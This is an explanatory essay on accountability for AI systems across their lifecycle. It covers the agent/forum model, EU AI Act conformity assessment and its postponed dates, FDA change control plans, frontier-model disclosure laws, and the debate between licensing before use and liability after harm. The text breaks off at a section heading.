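# Accountability over the life of an AI system: prevention, performance assessment, audit and response to harm

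## What accountability means over the life of an AI system

Accountability is a relation between two parties. One must explain and justify its conduct, and the other can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For artificial intelligence (AI), the party that must explain is usually the organisation that built a system (its developer, or "provider" in European Union law) or the one that put it to use (its deployer). The other party may be a regulator, a court, a board of directors or a person affected by the system. Scholars of public administration developed most of this vocabulary to describe governments and officials, and writers on AI later adopted it.

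Different people make the decisions at each stage of an AI system's life, from the first plan to its withdrawal. Others can demand that they account for those decisions before the system goes into use, at intervals while it runs, or after it has harmed someone. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about which of these does the most good and who should demand the account.

### Agent and forum

Most writers on AI accountability start from the definition that Bovens proposed for European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing information does not satisfy it, because the readers may not include anyone with the standing to question the publisher. Orders, laws and financial incentives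 do not satisfy it either, because they direct conduct without anyone having to justify anything. Bovens classes them as control, a broader category that includes accountability.

Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of punishment. Bovens includes it, but refers to "consequences" rather than sanctions so that ombudsmen count as forums, since in many countries they can obtain redress but cannot punish anyone. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them. They can include bad publicity and vetoes, and vetoes are important for checks made before a system is released.

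Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi apply the definition to AI in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the party that answers the "agent", meaning a person or organisation rather than an AI program that carries out tasks on its own. In their view, accountability balances delegation by making the agent answer for how it does the task it has been given. This requires three conditions. *Authority recognition* means that the forum accepts that the agent may do the task, and the agent accepts that the forum may call it to account. *Interrogation* means that the agent is open to outside scrutiny, so an organisation that answers only to itself is not accountable. *Limitation of power* means that the forum can monitor and evaluate the work, which keeps the agent from doing it however it likes.

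Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm and uses it to decide who gets a consumer loan. The bank meets the three conditions if it accepts the financial supervisor's right to ask about its lending, the supervisor's staff can ask about particular scores and get answers, and those answers can lead the supervisor to restrict the system. Delegation fits this case less well. A woman whose application the bank turns down never entrusted it with anything, and if she can demand reasons, it is because the law gives her that right. Bovens allows for this, pointing out that courts and professional bodies often act as forums without having delegated a task to anyone. Novelli and colleagues treat the delegator and the forum as one party for simplicity, but note that they can differ.

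Novelli and colleagues use seven questions to describe an accountability relation. They ask in what field the relation arises (context), which tasks the account covers (range), who answers (agent), and to whom (forum). They also ask what rules or benchmarks the forum judges by (standard), what procedure it uses to call the agent to account (process), and what follows (implications). In their example, a customer asks a bank to explain a creditworthiness algorithm that relies on discriminatory data, and may get the decision revised. The standard in that case is presumably the rule against discrimination.

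They also distinguish four goals that lawmakers pursue through accountability:

- *Compliance* binds the agent to legal, ethical and technical standards. The software firm builds its scoring model to meet them.
- *Report* secures records good enough to explain and justify what happened. The bank can say why it refused a given applicant.
- *Oversight* is the gathering and weighing of evidence about the agent's conduct, by someone with the competence and the power to do it.
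- *Enforcement* attaches consequences to the findings.

Lawmakers often stress one or two of these four and leave the rest to others. Novelli and colleagues hold that a regime missing one of them is still accountability, though only a surrogate for the full form. Bovens is stricter about enforcement, because his definition requires that the actor can face consequences. He counts publicity and loss of reputation as consequences, so the two accounts will disagree about few real cases. The stricter definition seems more useful for AI because it does not treat a company as accountable for publishing pages of documentation that nobody has the power to act on.

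### Preventive and reactive accountability

Novelli and colleagues also distinguish accountability by timing. Proactive accountability (called *ex ante* by other authors and preventive accountability here) consists of requirements set and checked before any harmful event. Reactive accountability, or *ex post*, consists of explanation, review, redress and sanction in response to such an event. This distinction rests on an older one in Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), between accountability as a virtue, a quality that good organisations have, and accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account.

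Preventive accountability emphasizes compliance and oversight in the form of preliminary checks. It gives less attention to enforcement, which is often needed only after prevention has failed. Reports can serve prevention by helping people choose. For example, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022, would have the Federal Trade Commission publish a repository of information on automated systems that make critical decisions. Reactive accountability emphasizes reporting and enforcement, and its oversight takes the form of review after the fact, for instance by a judge. Novelli and colleagues found both kinds in the draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, with the preventive kind dominant.

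Accountability can be preventive even though it concerns past conduct. Bovens writes that accountability is retrospective by nature, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists retrospection among the few points on which the academic literature agrees. A developer who seeks approval for a system has already chosen the data, trained the model and run the tests, and accounts for that conduct before any harm has come of it. Bovens describes a similar arrangement in politics, where a parliamentary committee makes a minister justify a position before a negotiation in Brussels and can force a change if the justification fails.

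This answer implies that a requirement nobody checks is only a form of control. The same is true of a developer's check on itself, unless somebody else can later demand the file and act on it. The draft AI Act let developers of some high-risk systems assess their own conformity with the law and required an outside body for others. How much accountability a self-assessment provides therefore depends heavily on the authorities that oversee it.

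### From planning to withdrawal

Official accounts of the AI lifecycle differ only in detail. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a 2022 draft by the standards institute NIST that lists seven stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model building and training, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, and use, including its effects on people. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* gives a similar sequence. Neither sequence includes withdrawal, though taking a system out of use is among the most serious consequences a forum can impose.

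*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) cites a systematic review by Wieringa, which concluded that accountability has to be established separately for each phase of an AI system's life. This is because the people, decisions, available evidence and instruments change from one phase to the next.

| Instrument | Usual stage | Usual trigger | What it should establish |
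|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Planning and design | Planned release | Whom the system could harm, and how |
| Conformity assessment | End of development | Planned release, or a major change | Whether the system meets legal requirements |
| Performance assessment | Testing, then operation | Planned release, calendar or change | Whether the system does what it is meant to do |
| Audit | Mostly operation | Calendar, sometimes an event | Whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria |
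| Incident report | Operation | Event | What happened, and to whom |
| Investigation | After an incident | Event | Why it happened, and who had a part in it |
| Liability | After harm | Event | Who must compensate whom |
| Withdrawal | End of use | Event, change or planned end | When use stops, and which duties remain |

The bank's loan system can pass through all of these. The steps below are illustrative, and a country's laws may require more or less.

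Before the bank buys the system, its credit department writes an impact assessment for the bank's risk committee. The department is the agent, and the committee is the forum. The standard is anti-discrimination law and the bank's own lending limits. The committee questions the department at a meeting and can refuse the purchase or require a loan officer to decide every application near the cut-off.

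During development the software firm is the agent. It compiles a technical file on its training data, its tests and the known limits of the model, and an assessor compares the file with the legal requirements. If the system does not meet them, the firm may not sell it. The AI Act treats credit assessment as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The regulation's recitals cite delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment.

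Once the system is in use, the bank's modelling team reports each quarter to the risk committee, and on request to the financial supervisor, how many approved borrowers have fallen behind on repayments and how refusal rates differ between groups. If the figures go beyond limits that the bank set in advance, the committee can order the team to recalibrate the model or can hand decisions back to loan officers. The software firm must also monitor its product. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that providers of high-risk systems must still maintain a post-market monitoring system, a systematic way to collect and review data on a system already in use.

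Once a year, an outside auditor examines a sample of decisions and the bank's controls against stated criteria. The auditor cannot order the bank to do anything, but reports the findings to the board and the supervisor, who can. Bovens calls this "diagonal" accountability, in which the body that examines has few powers of its own but reports to one that has them.

Suppose applicants from one district then discover that the bank has refused nearly all of them. The bank files an incident report with the regulator. The regulator investigates, demands records from both the bank and the software firm, and checks what it finds against discrimination law. It may impose a fine or issue an order to stop. In a separate claim for compensation, a court decides which company should pay. If the bank then withdraws the system, it must still account for the system to the regulator and the refused applicants,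 and keep the records that applicants would need to contest old decisions.

### What sets the process going

These instruments can be both preventive and reactive. The yearly audit is the clearest example. It seems reactive because the auditor reviews decisions the bank has already made, but no harmful event prompts it, and if the bank corrects the model, later applicants benefit. Liability can also be both. A court acts after harm, but a firm that expects to pay for discrimination has a reason to test for it while still designing the model. Bovens observes that actors commonly adjust their policies in anticipation of a forum's verdict. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a process that starts with a forum's request for an explanation and proceeds through response, debate and judgement to sanction. It argues that the judgement or sanction should lead to changes in the AI system. When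 it does, the reactive procedure also helps prevent harm to other people.

Accountability is more practical to classify by what triggers the demand for an account. Four triggers are common, and each has its own typical way of failing.

A *planned release* gives the forum its best bargaining position, because the forum can withhold something the developer wants. But the forum sees the system before real applicants have used it. NTIA, summarising public comments, accepts that nobody can identify all the risks before deployment, partly because deployers adapt systems and use them in ways the developer did not intend.

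Scheduled audits take place whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but faults can go undetected between them. A fault that enters a loan system the week after an annual audit can affect nearly a year of applicants.

A *change in the system* is a sensible time to reassess it, provided that someone notices the change and agrees that it counts. This is harder with current AI than with older software. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They point out that providers alter models and their safety layers after release, and that deployers alter the instructions and documents the models draw on. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. The inputs, or their relation to outcomes, can also change while the software stays the same, which engineers call drift.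 For example, if interest rates jump, an income that used to be enough to repay a loan may no longer be. A rule that requires a new check only when the software changes will miss drift.

An *event* brings the most specific evidence, because there is a person, a date and a decision to examine. But somebody has to recognise the event for what it is. The applicant in the example sees her own refusal but not the refusal rate for her district, so there may be no complaint unless she compares her result with her neighbours'.

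Approval before release can still be called preventive, and redress after harm reactive. Much of the work between them, whether scheduled or prompted by an update, is a mixture of both.

### Many hands, gaps and surpluses

In the district case, the regulator's first difficulty is finding out who did what. Scholars of government call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold to account. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 1996 analysis of computing by Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper. She found the problem at four levels: no one person in a company makes all the development decisions; separate groups of engineers write separate modules, some of which come from outside; programs depend on other programs; and hardware can fail as well as code. Machine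 learning involves more people at each step, from defining the task to choosing the data, the type of model and the measure of success. It also adds pre-trained models, which many people have already worked on before the buyer uses them.

In the loan system, one person may have chosen ten years of old loans as training data, and another may have decided that a single missed payment makes someone a bad borrower. The bank set the cut-off. The refusals in the district could come from any of these choices or their combination. Cooper and colleagues add that it can be as unclear who the forum is as who the agent is. The account might be due to the applicant who was refused a loan, or to everyone in the group that faced a higher risk of refusal.

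Suppliers and customers often know less about each other's work than accountability requires. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers, who took responsibility for the components they directly controlled but could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated user such as the bank may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. The supplier may withhold what it knows, probably for commercial reasons; the supplier may not know about the risk either; or the risk may come from the interaction of several components and appear only in use.

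Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *No One to Blame*. From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they derive 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort will produce accountability. These include diffusion within and between organisations, and erosion over time as developers hand systems on, models drift and updates accumulate. One interviewee wondered whether a developer still answers for a model that has spent six months learning from new data in use. The interviews show how practitioners understand the problem, but not how common it is. Nguyen and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where the arrangement of actors, systems and institutions stays as it is. A legislature could change that arrangement by making the bank answerable whatever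 its suppliers did.

According to Bovens, a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to his or her contribution. He considers proportionate individual blame the fairest, while holding the organisation to account means the forum doesn't have to search for individuals. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation to account. This works less well when the contributors are separate companies, which is why NTIA wants both developers and deployers to answer according to their roles. NTIA would have developers tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers tell developers about adaptations and actual effects.

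The bank may also answer to several forums, such as a financial supervisor, a data protection authority, an AI regulator, its auditors and the courts, each with its own criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. According to Novelli and colleagues, many hands and many eyes, when badly handled, lead to accountability gaps, where nobody answers, and accountability surpluses, where procedures pile up to little purpose. The same system can have both. Five authorities may ask the bank for overlapping documents while none of them questions the company that supplied the training data. Adding another forum would then increase the surplus without closing the gap.

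### Five views

There are five competing views about where to put the effort. Advocates of *controls before use* want developers to satisfy a forum before anyone is exposed to the system, because some harm can't be repaired and developers are most willing to make changes while they still need permission. Supporters of *liability after harm* want courts to make the responsible company pay, which leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the system best and gives them a reason to choose well. Supporters of *continuous performance assessment* think the evidence that matters comes from the system in use, so they want developers and deployers to measure results against stated criteria for as long as it runs. Supporters of *independent audit* doubt that companies will report faithfully on themselves and want outsiders to examine the evidence. Supporters of *oversight bodies* think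 findings achieve little unless someone can act on them, so they want standing groups with the power to intervene and, if necessary, stop a system.

These approaches can be combined, but time, money and skilled inspectors are limited, and the views differ on matters of fact. If tests before release are poor predictors of what happens in use, approval is less useful and monitoring more so. Liability and investigation both require somebody to notice the failure and connect it to the system, so it matters how often failures come to light and who finds them. The case for audit depends on whether auditors discover problems that companies have missed or hidden, and on whether companies then change what they do. How the instruments affect one another is also uncertain. The records a firm compiles for approval may help a court establish fault years later, but the firm may also use the approval as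 a defence, and the fear of being sued may discourage it from writing down what it knows.

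## The case for controls before a system is used

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applications, and the software has learned to mark down people with gaps in their careers. Nobody tells rejected applicants that software ranked them, and each sees only her own result. By the time someone has compared enough rejections to suspect a pattern, thousands of people may have taken worse jobs or gone without one. A court could award them money but could not restore the lost years of experience. The firm could have looked for the fault before its first sale by testing the software on pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap.

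Advocates of prevention point to situations in which the harm is hard to undo, its victims are scattered and know little about what happened to them, and the developer has the data, the model and the staff to find the problem. They conclude that the developer should have to show that the system is fit for use before anyone depends on it.

### Licensing and the burden of proof

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose that a high-risk system be unlawful until its developer has shown a public authority that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. This would shift the burden of proof. A rejected applicant who sues has to prove that the software discriminated, and she loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under licensing, the firm would have to prove that its software does not discriminate,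 so inconclusive evidence would count against the firm. Evidence about a new system is often limited, so who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome.

Malgieri and Pasquale find a model in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. They read this as a presumption that automated decisions are unlawful until the organisation justifies them. But the GDPR does not require organisations to obtain authorisation before starting high-risk processing, so the justification may go unexamined until something has gone wrong.

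Malgieri and Pasquale consider penalties after the event a poor substitute for controls before release, because developers often have far more resources than the authorities that supervise them, litigation takes years, and a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. A late ban can also do harm. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then against ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think both decisions were right, but point to reports of distress among users who had come to depend on the products. A regulator that acts this late has to choose between leaving an unlawful product in use and taking it away from people who rely on it. The evidence of distress comes from press reports, which are not enough to establish how many users suffered. Requiring a licence would have avoided the regulator's dilemma only if the faults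 were visible before release.

A licensing authority can also approve a system for one purpose and refuse it for another. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research on people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. Machine learning detected tremors in their mouse movements that no human observer could have seen. An authority could license a health provider to use that inference for early diagnosis, and refuse a company that wanted to discriminate against the people identified. It might also allow face recognition to find terrorists but not to ticket speeding drivers.

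The proposal would start with the largest companies, for instance those whose systems affect more than a million people, and licence fees would help pay for the regulator. Malgieri and Pasquale do not want to exempt small firms altogether, since a start-up that scores students can do serious damage. They also accept that a company may obtain a licence and then let its standards slip, so they would add audits and renewals, much as older drivers must renew their licences. They leave for later work the grounds for refusing a licence and the cost of running the scheme.

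### The European route

Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to this proposal, though for most systems it relies on the developer's own check. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains its design by two principles: precaution, which means acting before there is proof of harm, and proportionality, which means fitting the burden to the risk. The Act bans a few uses, regulates high-risk uses tightly, requires transparency in some others and leaves most alone.

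Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. A tool on that list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. Software that ranks candidates will not qualify, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A firm that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before release, and the authorities can ask to see them.

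For the firm in the example, the route to market under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) runs as follows.

1. *Risk management.* The firm identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that it can reasonably expect. It reduces them where it can, tests the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Here the career-gap fault should come to light. The firm must repeat the process throughout the system's life.
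2. *Quality management.* The firm writes down who is responsible for what, and how it designs, tests and changes its products, handles data and deals with regulators. This concerns the organisation more than the particular product.
3. *Technical documentation.* It compiles a file on the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits, along with its plan for monitoring the product after sale. The file has to be clear enough for an authority to judge compliance from it.
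4. *Conformity assessment.* The firm, or in some cases an outside body, checks the system and the file against the Act's requirements.
5. *Declaration and registration.* The firm signs a declaration that the system conforms, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database before putting it on the market.

Developers of CV-screening systems carry out their own *conformity assessment*. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, so do developers of every other Annex III system except biometric ones, by a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its own technical file to see whether the product meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. The firm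 cannot produce any of this material during the assessment, as the unofficial guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* points out, so the assessment only shows whether the firm did the work earlier.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, may need assessment by a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. A developer that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has adopted for this purpose) may assess the system itself or use a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the developer has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. That body examines the quality management system and the technical file, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out, and then monitors the quality system. It can also examine the training data and run further tests.

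When a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift contains AI, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure that already applies to the product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

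The firm in the example bears most of the burden of proof that it would bear under a licence, but no one has to approve its product before release. A national authority may later demand the file and order the product off the market, but only if it chooses to investigate. Malgieri and Pasquale, writing about the draft Act, called its approach "timid". They objected that developers need not publish their justifications, that the list of high-risk uses might prove too rigid and that the draft did not mention fairness as a principle. An applicant can learn from the public database that a system exists and what it is for, but she cannot see the test results there.

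### The postponed timetable

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the date when requirements start to apply to credit scoring, recruitment and the other uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If the firm lawfully sells one copy of its CV software before the December date, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its product early and then put off redesigning it, even when a redesign would remove a fault.

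### Impact assessments

A developer's documentation describes the product, but much of the harm depends on how a deployer, such as an employer, uses it. In an impact assessment, the deployer sets out before use whom the system will affect, for how long and how often, what could go wrong for them, who will supervise the system, and how people can complain.

Under the AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the impact on fundamental rights and report the results to the authority. A city council that used AI software to screen job applicants would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer using the same software would not, even though the applicants it rejected would be no better informed than the council's. The European Union has since told the AI Office, the Commission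 body that supervises parts of the Act, to prepare a questionnaire for deployers. Deployers may also reuse relevant parts of the assessment they already make under data protection law, which saves work but could lead them to answer questions about discrimination with text they wrote about privacy.

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law that requires impact assessments and reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported in March that the state had delayed the law until at least June 2026, so there was no evidence yet of its effects.

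### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before companies may sell them. For example, a company that makes software to flag possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays sends the FDA its test results, and the FDA can refuse to allow the sale. Most such devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is easier than proving from scratch that the product is safe and effective.

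Under the ordinary rules, a significant change to the software needs a new submission to the FDA. That suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than models whose makers want to retrain them every few months. In December 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI two years later. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

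For the X-ray software, the plan might cover retraining on images from new makes of scanner. It would name the test data and the minimum sensitivity, and the company would not release a version that fell below the minimum. The company could not use the plan to turn a tool for adults into one for children, because that would change the intended use. The agency approves a method for making changes rather than each resulting version, and relies on the company to follow it.

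The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the developer specified them in the original assessment and technical file. For the CV software, however, the developer both writes and approves the plan for these changes.

### Disclosure without permission

California and New York chose disclosure rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more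 than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them.

No official has to approve either document. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure by the company to follow its own framework. This gives the law more force than a duty only to publish, because a forum can enforce the company's promises. But the company also writes the standard by which the forum will judge it, so a developer with a vague framework runs less legal risk than one that commits to precise limits.

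New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor instead follows California's approach and relies on published frameworks and reports.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue for leaving frontier developers some freedom because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are young, and the developers are best placed to invent better ones. A detailed testing procedure required now might be obsolete within a year. Schuett and colleagues would therefore start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest,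 so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles, a check that publication alone does not provide.

### Setting limits for agents

Approval before release assumes that most of the important decisions about a system are made before it is used. This is less true of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose an employer replaces its ranking software with an agent that reads applications, writes to candidates, asks for missing papers and schedules interviews. Each step is minor, but if the agent repeatedly asks people with foreign qualifications for one more document, many of them may drop out before anyone rejects them.

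Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people cannot supervise such an agent adequately by reacting to what it does. If a manager approves every message, the employer gains little from having an agent. If she reviews overall patterns each month, she discovers the delays only after the candidates have gone. She therefore has to exercise much of her control beforehand, by writing what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. This sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must work within, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. She might forbid the agent to ask anyone for documents twice, and have it refer unfamiliar qualifications to a person. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round.

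Managers set limits for their subordinates and judge the results later. Human subordinates learn much of what a manager wants through training, conversation and workplace habits, and she can ask whether they have understood. Baum and colleagues think none of this works reliably with an AI agent, so she has to write down purposes that she could leave unspoken with a colleague. Because she sets the limits in advance, she has the opportunity to take precautions, and so she must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault.

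This argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of how well such limits work. It is most persuasive for irreversible harms, since a weekly review may be enough for a mistake like a badly scheduled meeting. The manager can forbid only what she has thought of, although each inspection should improve the next agenda. Baum and colleagues add that a rule may lose its meaning when someone turns it into instructions for the agent, that the agent may not comply, and that the inspection may miss the breach. They present advance limits as a complement to intervention during and after the work.

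The agenda contributes to accountability only if a regulator, a court or a candidate can ask the manager why she set those limits and not others.

### Expertise, standards and changing products

Critics of licensing often accept that prevention would be desirable but doubt that governments can do it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine whether the technical methods needed for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing exist, and whether any institution in the United States could apply them. They find no agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems, and no agreed measures for many of the qualities lawmakers want. They also warn that some rules could favour powerful incumbents over new competitors.

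The lack of agreed measures is more than a temporary gap in the research. Guha and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for jobs, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second are suitable. The software shortlists 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of those it shortlists in each group are suitable. It therefore shortlists 20% of the unsuitable people in the first group but 5% of those in the second.

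| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 20% |

The software treats the groups alike on the first two measures, but an unsuitable person in the first group is four times as likely to get an interview as one in the second, and the overall rates differ widely. As long as the groups differ in this way and the software makes mistakes, no adjustment will equalise every measure. An authority that requires "non-discrimination" therefore has to say which differences it will tolerate, a choice that is as much political as technical.

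Malgieri and Pasquale can answer that lawmakers have made such choices before. US credit law forbids lenders to use race, sex or religion in scoring, and an authority could refuse a licence to any system that used them. This approach works for forbidden inputs but does not settle which measure of outcome to use. The CV software could also disadvantage women through career gaps without using sex as an input.

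The European Union postponed its own requirements because of delays, which supports critics' doubts about whether such controls are practical. To find enough assessors, it will let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI inside them for 18 months, under certain conditions, while they apply for designation under the AI Act. The amended Act also promises the AI Office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount.

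Defenders have several answers to the objection that regulators lack expertise. Malgieri and Pasquale point to the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's work, and think existing standards bodies will have to adapt until better institutions exist. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise and information, but believe they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. For example, an inspector might find a flaw in a test that she could not have designed. This approach still needs capable inspectors, and Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that capacity urgently. It also assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty about what a principle requires, which is plausible for a frontier developer with a large legal department but much less so for a recruitment software firm with twenty employees.

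The EU lets small firms submit simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept. This should reduce the advantage that fixed compliance costs give incumbents. The amended Act requires the level of protection to stay the same. Whether shorter documentation can support an equally thorough assessment will depend on the form, which the Commission has yet to design under the Omnibus.

Guha and colleagues also suggest that regulators may put the check in the wrong place. For example, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more to prevent biological weapons than a licence for language models. They were writing about the models of 2023, and models have become much more capable since. Their example still gives regulators a reason to ask, before creating a licence, which step towards the harm is easiest to block.

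Critics also fear that approval will hold back necessary changes to a product. If every improvement requires a new review, a company may leave a known fault in place to avoid the delay. Change control plans answer much of this objection when the developer knows in advance what it will want to change. They help less when the CV software runs on another company's language model, because that company may replace the model for its own reasons. To deal with this, the European Union requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide, and the Omnibus added fines for those that do not comply. If the recruitment firm is told about a new model, it could repeat its paired-CV tests before switching; otherwise it may not know that its technical file is out of date.

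## The case for liability after harm

Advocates of liability would let a maker of X-ray software update its product without prior approval, but would make the company pay if a patient died because the new version missed a collapsed lung. The company, which knows its product best, would decide which scanners to test the update on, how many old images to recheck and whether to release the update.

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the disagreement between researchers who expect an AI catastrophe soon and those who think such fears will hold back useful products. A legislature that writes detailed rules, or an agency that approves products, has to take a side in that dispute before acting, and may choose badly. A court can wait for an injury and then make the company pay for it. Because the amount a company pays depends on how much harm its product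 causes, people who think the risks are small should expect such a rule to cost little.

Weil also points out that markets protect customers better than strangers. A hospital that finds its X-ray software unreliable can buy another product. People whose identities an AI agent steals never bought the agent, so they cannot punish its maker by switching to a competitor. The maker therefore has too little reason to protect them unless the law makes it pay for the harm. Weil thinks liability corrects this better than approval does. A company that has met the approval requirements gains little by exceeding them, but under liability it gains from any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, for as long as the product is in use.

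Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion after examining the draft AI Act in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. They thought the draft's requirement for complete and error-free training data was impossible to meet, partly because the facts a model learns go out of date. They would instead make liability the main instrument, so that a company has to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it after a breach. They would divide liability between developers and deployers according to how often the system is used and where the harmful input came from.

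Other supporters of liability give it a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that AI developers impose risks on people who have no say.

### Four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

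- *Knowledge of risk.* If companies know more than the regulator about the dangers of what they do and the cost of reducing them, they should choose the precautions, which favours liability.
- *Ability to pay.* A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
- *Chance of escaping suit.* The same is true of a company whose victims may never sue, because the harm is spread thinly or is hard to trace.
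- *Administrative cost.* Courts and lawyers are expensive, but they become involved only when something goes wrong. A regulator has to check harmless companies too. This usually favours liability.

Shavell concluded that the law is broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating many hazards to health and the environment.

Liability after harm suits some AI systems better than others. It suits the X-ray software because the company knows its product well, and a patient with a missed diagnosis usually knows that something went wrong and which hospital treated her. It suits the CV-ranking software less well, since rejected applicants rarely learn what happened to them. If a model helped someone build a weapon, the damage could exceed the value of the model's developer, leaving it unable to pay in full.

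The first consideration also needs qualification, because a company can know its product well without knowing how dangerous it is. In an extension of the model described below, Shavell assumes the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. Companies that underestimate the harm then take too little care, even if courts always make them pay for it. A recruitment firm with twenty employees may know exactly how it built its software but not how often such software discriminates.

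### The choice of care

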